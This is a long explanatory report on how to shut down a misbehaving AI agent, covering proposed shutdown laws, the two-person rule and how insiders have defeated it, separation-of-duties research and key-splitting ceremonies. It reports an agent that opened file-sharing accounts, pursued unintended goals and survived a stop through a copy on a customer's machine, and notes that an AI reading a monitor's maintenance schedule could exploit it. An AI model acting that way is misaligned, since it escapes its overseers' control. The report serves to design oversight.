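Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process to shut down a system that goes rogue. Perez bases his case more on who holds the evidence and the controls. The developer usually knows the most about its model but has reason to keep it running. When an agent depends on several firms, each may be unable to make the others act.

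Perez draws a comparison with the effort to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary coalition, which one participant recalled "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would let the responsible agency order cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways between agents and their tools to interrupt specified activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would include the agency's reasons, the conditions for restarting, and who could certify that the company had met them. It would expire unless the agency showed a fresh need for it.

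Not all AI companies oppose letting the government block deployments. While contesting the June directive, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe ones if it used a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill names the official, but the objection is strong on the other two points. The four capabilities the bill requires belong to the company operating the AI system, and Perez notes that none of them covers the servers, chips or power supply. A copy of an agent's program on a customer's machine could survive the order, as Fennick's did.

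The threshold for an order is also loose. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An invoice agent that opens file-sharing accounts might qualify, if the company behind it were large enough. The main restraint on the Secretary would then be the requirement to respond proportionately.

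Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature. According to Giella, Gates believes that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist shutdown, and that policymakers should mandate monitoring instead. OpenAI's successful shutdown of its agents in July partly supports him, but its monitoring had raised an alert weeks earlier and people had decided to carry on.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an order could interrupt work at businesses that depend on a model. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not expressly require the Secretary to consider these again when issuing an order.

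A government power to order a stop makes most sense where several firms must act together or one refuses to act. It is a poor substitute for quick action inside a firm, because an official has to learn of the incident, consult colleagues and find the right firm, and then somebody at that firm must still carry out the order.

### Which employee must be able to act?

The AI Act comes closest to specifying who may order a stop. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer chooses those people, and the Act does not prescribe how many it needs or who covers for them at night. An agent that reconciles invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so Fennick's customer might have no duty to appoint an overseer.

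Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, requires providers of "high-impact" AI to assign human oversight, but it does not require the overseer to be able to shut the system down. H.R. 9917 places its duties on the company as a whole. Fennick could satisfy such a rule because Joel had the technical means to stop the agent, but he would still have spent half an hour waiting for the duty director to answer her phone.

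The PAUSE Act, a California bill on companion chatbots that did not become law, was more specific about a role inside the company. If a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to silence the chatbot until a human moderator, either an employee or agent of the operator, reviewed the exchange and decided what to do next. Nobody would have needed permission to begin the pause.

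## What does a two-person rule protect against, and how have insiders defeated it?

AI companies use the two-person rule to protect their models' weights, and they could apply it to shutdowns too. Banks and railways used the rule long before armies did, and thieves have been getting around it for as long. Some of their methods would work equally well on the staff who control an AI system.

### From strongboxes to missile silos

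The two-person rule is older than the Cold War missile launches shown in films, in which two officers turn their keys together. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, describes its use in 1855. The South-Eastern Railway was carrying £12,000 in gold from London towards Paris, in safes that needed two different keys. It kept one key in London and the other at the port of Folkestone, so that nobody on the train between them could open a safe. But the company guarded the keys badly. A career criminal got a wax impression of the London key from a railway employee, and made his own impression of the Folkestone key, which another employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. He used copies of the keys to take the gold during the journey.

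Bankers began to write the rule down because they feared lawsuits. If a customer claimed that jewels had vanished from a safe-deposit box, the company wanted to be able to show that no employee could have opened the box alone. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys while the customer was out of sight. It advised companies never to keep a copy of a renter's key, and to open and close the vault only with two people present. By 1914 an Illinois company was telling a court that the two-key box was its ordinary practice.

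Pedersen asks three questions about each case: what threatens the asset, how to build the rule around that threat, and how to know that the people with access are protecting the asset. The railway knew that thieves wanted the gold and chose its locks accordingly, but nobody checked on the keys.

The asset is harder to identify in an AI shutdown, because the company has to protect both its customers' use of a system and its own ability to interrupt that use.

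Other industries have adapted the rule to their own threats. In casinos, people from unrelated departments, often a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission, watch the money being counted. Drug manufacturers require employees to work in pairs when they enter a vault of controlled ingredients, weigh what they remove and move it around the plant.

Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built a system called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), in which two administrators each make the same change on separate copies of a computer system. The change takes effect only if the copies match. When the researchers asked test users to plant back doors, no two built the same one, so ISE-T caught them all. It would not catch two administrators who had agreed on a back door beforehand. It is still a stronger check than an approval button, because the second administrator has to make the change rather than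 glance at it.

### What the second person must be able to do

The US Air Force designates "no-lone zones" around its nuclear weapons, which nobody may enter alone. Each person in the pair must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, know the task, have completed safety training and be assigned to the work. Each must also be able to recognise an incorrect or unlawful act quickly. A 1979 Navy report listed only a "two-man rule" for access, and Pedersen considers the added duty to detect errors a major development.

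Reliability programmes assess a person's emotional stability and trustworthiness as well as their training. High-security sites typically continue the checks after hiring by watching for changes in behaviour and encouraging staff to report worrying signs in colleagues. The International Atomic Energy Agency also recommends that team members switch with one another so that they don't become complacent.

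As of 1987, American missile submarines relied on involving many people in a launch instead of on the coded locks that protected other nuclear weapons. The whole crew heard the announcement of a launch order, and two teams of officers that did not include the captain verified it. Crew members who had no part in the launch itself held the keys and handed them over. A small group, whatever its members' ranks, could hardly have launched a missile in secret.

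The two-person rule for nuclear launches works so well partly because doing nothing is safe. If one officer is ill, suspicious or asleep, the missile doesn't launch. But if shutting down an AI agent requires two people and one doesn't act, an agent that is already breaking into someone's servers can continue.

AI companies may also find it hard to get their staff to accept the rule. Pedersen found that staff in biological laboratories regarded two-person controls as a burden and pushed back against them. Many researchers in those laboratories come from universities, as do many AI researchers.

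### When thieves coerce both people

On 26 November 1983, six armed men entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport. Two guards held keys to the vault, and each knew only part of the combination. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards and threatened them until they opened the vault. They left with gold worth £26 million. Another employee, who pretended to be a victim, had given the robbers a front-door key, details of the alarm and the names of the two guards.

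The Northern Bank in Belfast also needed two officials to open its vault. On the night of 19 December 2004, criminals took over the homes of Chris Ward and his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, posing as police officers to get into McMullan's. They held Ward's family and kidnapped McMullan's wife. The next day both men worked a normal shift, waited for their colleagues to leave and let the gang in. The thieves took £26.5 million. Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him.

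Neither robbery required the two keyholders to be dishonest, so vetting would not have prevented either one. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) points out that no background check can stop people from protecting their families. The two-person rule may even have made the criminals' planning simpler, because once an insider had identified the keyholders, the gang knew exactly whom to threaten.

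A security consultant for American credit unions suggests a better arrangement for opening a branch. One employee checks the building alone while a colleague watches from outside and stays on the phone with her. If she doesn't come out and give the all-clear in time, the colleague calls the police. A robber hiding inside can threaten the employee he catches, but she can't open the vault without her colleague in the car park.

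An AI company could apply the same idea to restarts by choosing approvers who work in different places and keeping the duty list private. This would make coercion harder but not impossible, since the Belfast gang controlled two households in one night. Fennick's duty director would have been easy to find because everyone at the company knew about the director's authority.

### The pilot who locked the door

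On 24 March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited until the captain went to the toilet, then set the aircraft to descend into the French Alps. The captain had an emergency code for the cockpit door, but Lubitz used a switch that disabled the keypad for up to five minutes. All 150 people on board died.

Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. The override let a pilot keep the door locked if hijackers forced a member of the cabin crew to enter the code. It also let Lubitz, alone in the cockpit, lock out the only person who could have stopped him. His employer's vetting did not help, as records at Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, described him as "100 percent fit".

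A company could easily build the same flaw into a shutdown system. Suppose one engineer can freeze everyone else's credentials during a suspected hack. The freeze would lock an intruder out of the controls, but a malicious engineer could also use it to lock out colleagues. At least one separately controlled way to stop the AI should keep working during any such lockout.

Three days after the crash, EASA (2015), the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. Lufthansa adopted the two-person rule the same day, although its chief executive had said it was unnecessary, according to Reuters' *In reversal, crash-hit Lufthansa agrees to two-crew in cockpit rule* (2015). Canada ordered its airlines to follow the rule. American airlines already followed it voluntarily, and their regulator made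 it compulsory.

Under the new procedure, a flight attendant would usually take the absent pilot's place. This falls well short of the nuclear standard, because a flight attendant may not recognise a wrong altitude setting. But the attendant can open the door, so the rule made it harder for one person to shut out a colleague.

The European pilots' association objected that the rule gave cockpit access to people who knew nothing about flying and had sometimes passed less stringent background checks. In 2016 EASA asked the industry whether its recommendation had worked. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) shows that pilots made up 86 per cent of respondents, and that many said the rule created more risks than it removed. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that EASA revised its advice that July, allowing airlines to decide after a risk assessment whether to keep two people in the cockpit.

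German airlines abandoned the rule in April 2017, according to DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017). Their association said an evaluation had found no gain in security. Its concerns included the "frequent and predictable opening of the cockpit door" (Associated Press, 2017). The airlines kept other measures, including psychological testing and access to counselling for pilots. European policy is still permissive, and the recommendations in EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued this May, are not mandatory.

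It is hard to tell whether Europe was right to relax the rule. Pilots know the cockpit best, but they were the people under observation, and a survey of their opinions can't measure how many disasters the rule prevents. Deliberate crashes are so rare that a few years without one prove little. The objection about the door is still a good one, because a safeguard against insiders gave outsiders a regular opportunity. A company that phones a second approver several times a night would likewise teach an impostor when to call and what to ask for.

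The crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999 shows that rank matters too. In Pedersen's account, the pilot who brought the aircraft down waited for a senior colleague to leave the cockpit, then ordered a younger first officer out. A second person is a poor safeguard if the first can dismiss them. If an AI company pairs a vice-president with an engineer from her own department, it should at least let the engineer refuse an order without risking his job.

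### What managers tend to overlook

Bunn and Sagan collected mistakes from banks, casinos, armies and intelligence services for nuclear security managers. One mistake is to assume that insiders never conspire. In 1984, after ordering an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi received death threats, and officials sent extra guards to her residence. Some officials also suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, because she could not claim to be secular while excluding one community from her house. That October, two of the Sikh bodyguards killed her, one a long-serving favourite and the other a recent recruit.

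Sorting guards by religion would have been a crude and unjust way to find two killers. A more useful lesson is that guards have the best access of anyone, so trusting them completely leaves a large gap in a security plan. In a database that Hoffman and colleagues compiled at the RAND Corporation in 1990, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Insider conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in the database. That figure is weak evidence of how often pairs conspire under a two-person rule, since the rule gives a determined thief a reason to recruit a partner.

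In another of their cases, Matthew Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff had to pass through two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, when entering or leaving a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff switched it off and relied on the less sensitive Russian one. Everyone who worked there knew that a theft was less likely to be detected on a Thursday. A regular maintenance window for an AI monitor would give an insider the same opportunity, and perhaps the AI system too if it could read the schedule.

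The first edition of Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) lists separation of duties and least privilege second among its practices. It also advises extra caution with system administrators, because an administrator who controls the access rules may be able to approve his own request under another name. A two-person rule in software therefore depends on keeping the people who use it separate from the people who can edit it.

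### Can more guards make a place less secure?

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Engineers add spare components so that a machine keeps working when one breaks. Sagan argued that this reasoning fails when the spares are people who influence one another or share a weakness.

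*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner that had several hydraulic lines so that it could survive the loss of one. All of them ran through the same part of the fuselage, and a single accident cut them all. This is called a common-cause failure. Among guards, the common cause might be one traitor who lets in the attackers, and hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring a traitor.

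People also relax when they know that others are checking, which Sagan called shirking. NASA's Genesis space probe crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Sagan also thought that managers who feel well protected take greater risks, and Norman believed the same of drivers who wear seat belts. Norman warned that a dedicated worker may prop a locked door open with a waste basket to finish a job on time.

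Sagan's article drew several replies. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) answered that redundancy had little relevance to the problem and that managers should start by analysing risks. Extra guards are not necessarily redundant, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job alone. According to Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, which summarises the debate, a later critic, Yellman, thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy.

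Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that the effects were real but said there was no public data on their size. He also noted that a site needs enough guards to have a two-person rule at all. One traitor among five guards may decide a fight, but one among twenty probably won't.

Bunn showed that the effect of adding guards depends heavily on the assumptions about shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried a proportional reduction instead. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming their successes are independent.

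| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard cuts the chance by 15% | Each extra guard cuts the chance by 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards protect the site better than one, even on Sagan's pessimistic assumption. On that assumption, a third guard adds nothing, and five guards protect the site less well than one. On Bunn's milder assumptions, extra guards do little harm over this range. All of the percentages are invented, so they can't be used to determine how many people a real site needs. Bunn suggested finding out through exercises with mock attackers.

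Ghaffarzadegan later put Sagan's three ideas into a computer simulation. In the model, managers respond to a fall in security by hiring more guards, but they don't improve their capacity to supervise the larger force. Infiltration then rises until it outweighs the benefit of the new guards. Shirking makes the result worse. Overconfidence doesn't by itself, but it leaves the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it can't show how often real organisations behave this way, because Ghaffarzadegan built it from the same assumptions.

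This debate is a reason for AI companies to use one well-informed second reviewer rather than a long list of approvers. The reviewer also needs separate evidence. When Joel at Fennick saw the server go grey, he wrongly concluded that the agent had stopped, and a colleague looking at the same screen would have made the same mistake.

### Three kinds of insider and a stop

An insider might want to keep a dangerous AI system running, halt a useful one, or take away other people's power to halt a system. How a two-person rule affects each aim depends on which action requires a second person.

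| What the insider wants | If two people must agree to a stop | If two people must agree to restart, grant a bypass or change who has access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To block a stop | Makes it easier, because one refusal is enough | Makes it harder |
| To cause a harmful stop, as sabotage or for a ransom | Makes it harder | Can increase the ransom, if only two people are able to restart |
| To remove other people's power to stop (a senior group) | Makes it easier, if the group fills both posts | Makes it harder only if one of the two is independent of the group |

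In 2008, Terry Childs, a network administrator for San Francisco, locked everyone else out of the city's computer network for weeks. He was the only person with the passwords, and he refused to hand them over even after police arrested him. He eventually gave them to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. A rule requiring two people to approve each of his changes might have prevented the lockout, if his colleagues also had working access. But requiring two people to shut down the network would have given him another way to obstruct them.

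An insider who wants to block a shutdown may also sabotage the equipment in advance. In 2012, staff at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found engine coolant in the oil of a backup generator, which would have made it fail if the plant had lost outside power. An internal investigation found evidence of possible tampering. Nobody notices damage like this during ordinary work because the equipment sits idle until an emergency. An engineer who disables an AI cut-out could likewise go unnoticed unless someone else tests it regularly.

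A second signature works best against a harmful stop. An angry employee who wants to shut down a hospital's AI system would have to persuade, deceive or threaten a colleague. The employer may also get a warning. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan cite, found that 92 per cent of the cases followed a dismissal, dispute or other bad event at work, and that in 97 per cent supervisors or colleagues had already noticed worrying behaviour. However, the study covers only cases where somebody did commit sabotage, and most employees who quarrel with a manager never do.

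A short pause hardly needs that protection. Extortion is more serious because the insider may halt the system and then refuse to help restart it. If the company has only two restart approvers and requires both, either one can block the restart and demand money. The company needs spare approvers so that two others can restart the system without that person.

Senior insiders acting as a group are the hardest to guard against because they can write the rules and choose who signs. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, the guard company's managers told their staff up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards scored "outstanding", and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. Requiring more of those managers to sign off on the result would not have stopped them from certifying it falsely.

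Executives at an AI company could similarly take shutdown access away from the night shift and present the change as protection against rash employees. They might require every stop to be approved by two vice-presidents who both want the product to stay online. This would formally be a two-person rule, but an analyst who could once have paused the system would now need permission from the people with the most reason to refuse.

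The second signature has to come from someone the group can't appoint or dismiss. Casinos do this when they bring in a gaming commissioner to watch the count. The US government applied the idea on a larger scale in 1946, when it gave control of nuclear research to a civilian commission so that the armed forces could not develop the weapons alone. At an AI company, the independent signer could be a board member or an outside auditor, and executives would need that person's consent to take away anyone's stop authority. The company could also copy the submarines and announce every proposed change to the whole staff, including the analysts who would lose their access.

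## How does access-control research define and test separation of duties?

A company can choose independent signers and announce every change, yet still give one employee every power over a system because nobody has added up what that person's logins allow. Access control is the part of computer security that deals with who may do what on a system. Access-control researchers can state a separation rule precisely enough for a program to check it, and working through their definitions reveals mistakes that are easy to miss on an organisation chart.

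### From two keys to roles

The idea entered computer science in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended "separation of privilege". In a passage that Shostack reproduces in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, they credit Roger Needham with observing that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. If different people, organisations or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

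David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duties to commercial computing in 1987. They used the example of a purchase, which *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, breaks into four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, confirming that the goods have arrived and authorising payment. Clark and Wilson pointed out that a computer can keep its own records consistent but usually cannot check them against the stock in the warehouse. The records are more likely to match the stock if a different person performs each step. A shutdown needs a separate verifier for the same reason. Joel's screen at Fennick showed the server's status correctly but could not show the hospital's cloud account.

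*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) reports that Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that two conspirators could work together only by chance. Nash and Poland described a device that banks used to protect financial transactions. Each day the bank chose one or two officers from each of two separate groups, and every transaction needed one approval from each group. An AI company could choose its restart approvers from a trained pool in the same way, which would give an accomplice or an impostor less time to find out whom to approach.

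From the early 1990s, companies increasingly granted access through roles. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role such as "engineer" and then gives the role to people. This saves work, since a new engineer needs one role instead of forty permissions, but it makes it harder to see everything that somebody with several roles can do.

### Static and dynamic separation

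One way to separate duties is to forbid anyone from holding two particular roles. Simon and Zurko call this strong exclusion, or static separation, and consider it too rigid for most organisations, where people often have good reasons to do both jobs at different times. They collected several looser forms from earlier work and added a history-based form of their own.

| Form | Rule | What Joel could do at Fennick |
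| --- | --- | --- |
| Static | Nobody ever holds both roles | Execute stops, but never verify one |
| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but not use them at the same time | Execute a stop, switch roles and verify it |
| Object-based | Nobody acts twice on the same object | Execute the stop of one agent, then do nothing more to that agent |
| Operational | A person's roles together must not cover every step of the task | Order, execute and verify, if he can never restart |
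| History-based | A person may have permission for every step, but may not perform them all on the same object | Do any job, as long as a colleague does part of the work on each agent |

The simple dynamic form does not stop one person from completing a two-person task alone. A login session belongs to one person, so a task that needs two people always takes at least two sessions. Li and colleagues point out that one person can log in under the first role, do half the task, then log out and return under the second role to finish it. They argue that the rule limits how much power someone has at any one moment, so it enforces least privilege and not separation of duties. The American standard for role-based access control still calls it "dynamic separation of duty", so a buyer who sees that phrase in a product description should ask what records the software keeps from one session to the next.

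Static separation can also fail, but only when people change jobs. Li and colleagues imagine an employee, Bob, who orders goods, loses his permission to order and then gains permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order without ever having held both permissions at once. An engineer who executes a stop on Friday and joins the verification team on Monday could certify his own work in the same way. Fennick would have to close every open incident before moving him, or keep a record of who did what.

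History-based rules depend on that record and on recognising when two actions concern the same thing. If the software had given the restarted copy of Fennick's agent a new identity, a history-based rule would have treated it as a new case and let Joel do every job again.

### A definition that a program can check

Li and colleagues separate the goal, which is that a task should take several people, from the rules about roles that are supposed to achieve it. They write the goal as

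ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, where 1 < k ≤ n.

The p's are the n permissions that the task requires, and k is the smallest number of people who should be able to complete it. The policy holds when no group of fewer than k users has all n permissions between them. It is enough to check groups of exactly k − 1 users, because removing users from a group never adds permissions.

Suppose that after the Sunday incident, Fennick creates four permissions: order, execute, verify and restart. Anyone with all four could stop the hospital's agent, tamper with it, certify that nothing was wrong and restart it without a colleague noticing. Fennick therefore wants the four permissions (n = 4) to be split so that completing the full cycle takes at least two people (k = 2).

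The company creates four roles with one permission each. The Director can order a shutdown, the Engineer can execute it, the Checker can verify it, and the Restart Officer can restart the system. The company forbids anyone from being both Engineer and Checker, or both Director and Restart Officer. It later adds a fifth role, Night Cover, with permission to order, verify and restart when the director is asleep.

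| Employee | Roles | Permissions at first | Permissions after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya, duty director | Director | order | order, restart |
| Joel, engineer on call | Engineer, Night Cover | order, execute, verify, restart | execute |
| Lena, security engineer | Engineer | execute | execute |
| Marta, night analyst | Checker | verify | order, verify |
| Omar, risk officer | Restart Officer | restart | verify, restart |

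In the first version, Joel has all four permissions, even though no single role includes them all and nobody has broken either exclusion rule. He has one as an engineer, and Night Cover, which neither rule mentions, gives him the other three.

To fix this, Fennick abolishes Night Cover and distributes its permissions. It also replaces the rules about role names with a rule that nobody may hold both the execute and verify permissions. Marta can now order a stop herself at three in the morning. No two employees together hold all four permissions, so the full cycle takes three people, more than Fennick required.

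Exclusion rules remain the usual tool because they are easy to apply. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties*, the documentation for an identity-management product called midPoint, describes role exclusion as its basic mechanism. When two roles conflict, the software can refuse the assignment or trigger another step, such as an extra approval. But Fennick chose the wrong rules, so even software that enforced them perfectly would have accepted Joel's roles.

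A rule that only sets a number of people also doesn't account for their qualifications, so two vice-presidents who have never touched the system count the same as two engineers. In *Access control policy management*, Wang designed a formal language for policies that combine numbers with qualifications, such as requiring two people, at least one of whom is an engineer.

### Why checking can be hard

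With k = 2, checking the goal directly is simple. The program lists everything each person can do and looks for anyone with the full set, so a company with 100 employees needs 100 checks. With k = 5, the program may have to examine every group of four employees, about 3.9 million in all. With k = 7, there are more than a billion groups of six.

Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone names the group responsible, but no known method can quickly rule out every such group in all cases. The check is still quick for a shutdown team of twenty, because even with k = 3 there are only 190 pairs to examine.

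It is harder to check whether a set of exclusion rules will keep the company safe whatever roles it hands out in future. The program has to consider every combination of roles that the rules allow one person to hold. Five roles allow at most 32 combinations, while forty allow up to about a trillion. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete even in its simplest version, where each rule forbids one pair of roles and the goal is only that no single person can complete the task.

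Next-generation access control bases decisions on attributes of people and resources. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that deciding whether such a system is safe is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm is much faster than brute force under realistic conditions, but mutually exclusive attributes taken from real cases slowed it to near its worst performance.

These results describe the worst cases. Li and colleagues show how to translate the question about exclusion rules into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves quickly. A small team can take the even simpler precaution of recomputing each person's permissions after every role change. That check would have caught Joel's access on the day Fennick created Night Cover.

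### What happens when two people are away?

A company could satisfy any separation policy by giving nobody any permissions. Nobody could then misuse the stop button, or use it. Li, Tripunitara and Wang, in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, therefore proposed the opposite kind of requirement, an idea they formed in the wake of Hurricane Katrina, about emergencies that keep staff from reaching work. They write it as

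rp⟨P, s, d, t⟩.

P is the set of permissions that the task requires. The policy holds if, after any s people are removed, the rest can still form d separate teams. Each team must have at most t members, who together hold every permission in P.

Fennick needs only one team and doesn't mind how big it is. In that case the test is quick: each permission must have more than s holders. After the repair every permission has exactly two, so Fennick can lose any one employee and still complete the cycle. Losing two is a gamble. Of the ten possible pairs, four leave a gap:

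- without Joel and Lena, nobody can execute a stop;
- without Priya and Marta, nobody can order one;
- without Marta and Omar, nobody can verify one;
- without Priya and Omar, nobody can restart the agent.

Joel and Lena are both engineers, so they might attend the same conference or get sick from the same meal. With both away, Omar could see the problem and Priya could order a stop, but the agent would keep running. If Priya and Omar were away instead, the agent could be stopped on time and would stay off until one of them came back. The definition treats these two gaps as equal, but Fennick shouldn't, and could write a strict resiliency policy for order and execute and a looser one for restart.

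Even with everyone at work, the repaired team could not staff separate crews for two incidents at once, because each crew would need an engineer and two of the other three employees.

For every permission to remain available when any two people are absent, at least three people need to hold it. The number of employees required depends on which permissions Fennick wants to keep separate.

| Separation Fennick wants | Fewest employees who can provide it with any two away |
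| --- | --- |
| Nobody holds all four permissions | 4 |
| Nobody holds both execute and verify | 6 |
| No two people hold all four permissions between them | 8 |

The first two figures follow from a formula that Li and colleagues prove for k = 2. To tolerate s absences, each of the n permissions must go to s + 1 people, which makes (s + 1)n grants. Nobody may receive more than n − 1 of them, so the minimum number of people is (s + 1)n / (n − 1), rounded up. With two absences, four permissions require 12 / 3 = 4 people. Execute and verify alone require 6 / 1 = 6, because three people must be able to execute a stop and three others must be able to verify it.

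For k = 3, their general bound implies only that Fennick needs at least six people. Six are too few, because each would have to hold exactly two permissions, and some pair would then hold all four. Eight are enough if three of them can only restart and the other five share the remaining permissions, with nobody holding more than two.

A firm of five has too few people for this, which is a good argument for history-based separation. Suppose all five employees train for every job, and the software prevents anyone from verifying a stop they executed. Any two of them can then handle an incident, so three can be away. The drawback is that a thief who steals any one of the five accounts can choose which power to use, whereas under the repaired assignment Joel's account could only execute stops. Everyone also has to trust the record of who did what.

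Checking resiliency is computationally hard too when the company needs several separate teams or limits their size. This may not matter much in practice. Li and colleagues tested an algorithm on randomly generated cases with 100 users and ten permissions, checking whether six teams would remain after any three people left. It took about 1.7 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. A later paper, *Resiliency Policies in Access Control Revisited*, connects these problems with the workflow satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a company can staff every step of a task without breaking its own rules. Fennick could run a check like this before approving anyone's holiday, and would learn that Joel and Lena should not be away at the same time.

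### Splitting a key with arithmetic

Threshold secret sharing is harder for an administrator to get around than rules in software, because it splits a cryptographic key into shares that are useless until enough people combine them. Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It works because determining a straight line takes at least two points.

Suppose Fennick protects its restart control with a secret key, the number 7, and wants any two of three people to be able to recover the key. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock with eleven hours, numbered 0 to 10, so 11 becomes 0 and 13 becomes 2.

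1. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0.
2. It works out the height at three other places. At x = 1 the height is 10. At x = 2 it is 13, which becomes 2. At x = 3 it is 16, which becomes 5.
3. Priya receives the point (1, 10), Omar receives (2, 2) and Lena receives (3, 5). The computer then erases the line and the key.
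4. Omar is on holiday, so Priya and Lena combine their points. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the height changes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, which is 6 on this clock. That is 3 for each step. Going back one step from Priya's point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key.

Priya alone knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). The slope could be any of eleven numbers, and each would give a different key, so her share doesn't help her work out the key. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers. To require three people, the computer uses a parabola instead of a line, and higher thresholds need more complicated curves.

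Splitting the key protects it only while the shares are separate. Once Priya and Lena have combined their shares, whoever controls the computer they used could copy the key and never need a quorum again. Nothing in the scheme stops two people from combining their shares for a bad reason. If two of the three people lose their shares, nobody can recover the key from the remaining share, so Fennick would need a backup or a way to replace the lock.

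### The people who unlock the internet's root key

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has run a quorum of this kind since 2010. Its root key protects the domain name system, which translates names such as a bank's web address into numbers computers use. ICANN's *Inside the Room* explains that the root key signs a second key, which signs the data at the top of the system. If that chain of trust failed, criminals could send people to malicious sites without their noticing. Staff and outside volunteers typically meet four times a year to use the root key in a formal ceremony.

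IANA, the part of ICANN's operation that manages the root, sets out the current rules in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The key is kept inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it. Activating the device requires three of seven crypto officers. The officers must come from separate organisations that have no affiliation with ICANN, the affiliate that operates the root key, or Verisign, which runs the second key. Each officer has the key to a safe deposit box, and enough of them must stay in the room while the device is active.

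The policy publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, which is 11223344 on every card, so the PIN adds almost no security. The protection comes from the boxes, the locked building, the cameras and the other people in the room.

A different group of seven people holds shares for rebuilding the system from backups, and recovery takes five of them. Every year each holder must prove that they still have their share. Any company that splits a restart key would need a similar check, or it might not discover that a share was lost until it needed it.

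The latest ceremony took place on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper, Virginia, with the following day held in reserve. The records in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) include the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras and logs from the signing computer. ICANN is replacing the root key, and the participants prepared for more than one outcome. One signing log covers moving forward with the replacement, one covers staying at the same phase and two cover backing out. If the replacement causes trouble, the operators already have the signatures to back out and don't have to assemble a quorum during a crisis. An AI company could do the same by having its restart approvers sign off in advance on a return to the last safe version of a model.

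IANA's procedures must also cover the case where too few people can attend. In some circumstances, if senior executives on both sides approve, IANA may prepare signatures further ahead than usual and store them securely. It added that option in April 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home.

Even a well-rehearsed ceremony rarely goes exactly to plan. One crypto officer, writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described a ceremony as the first in their two years in the role with no exceptions to the script. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that a company should expect small departures from its restart procedure and have someone record each one.

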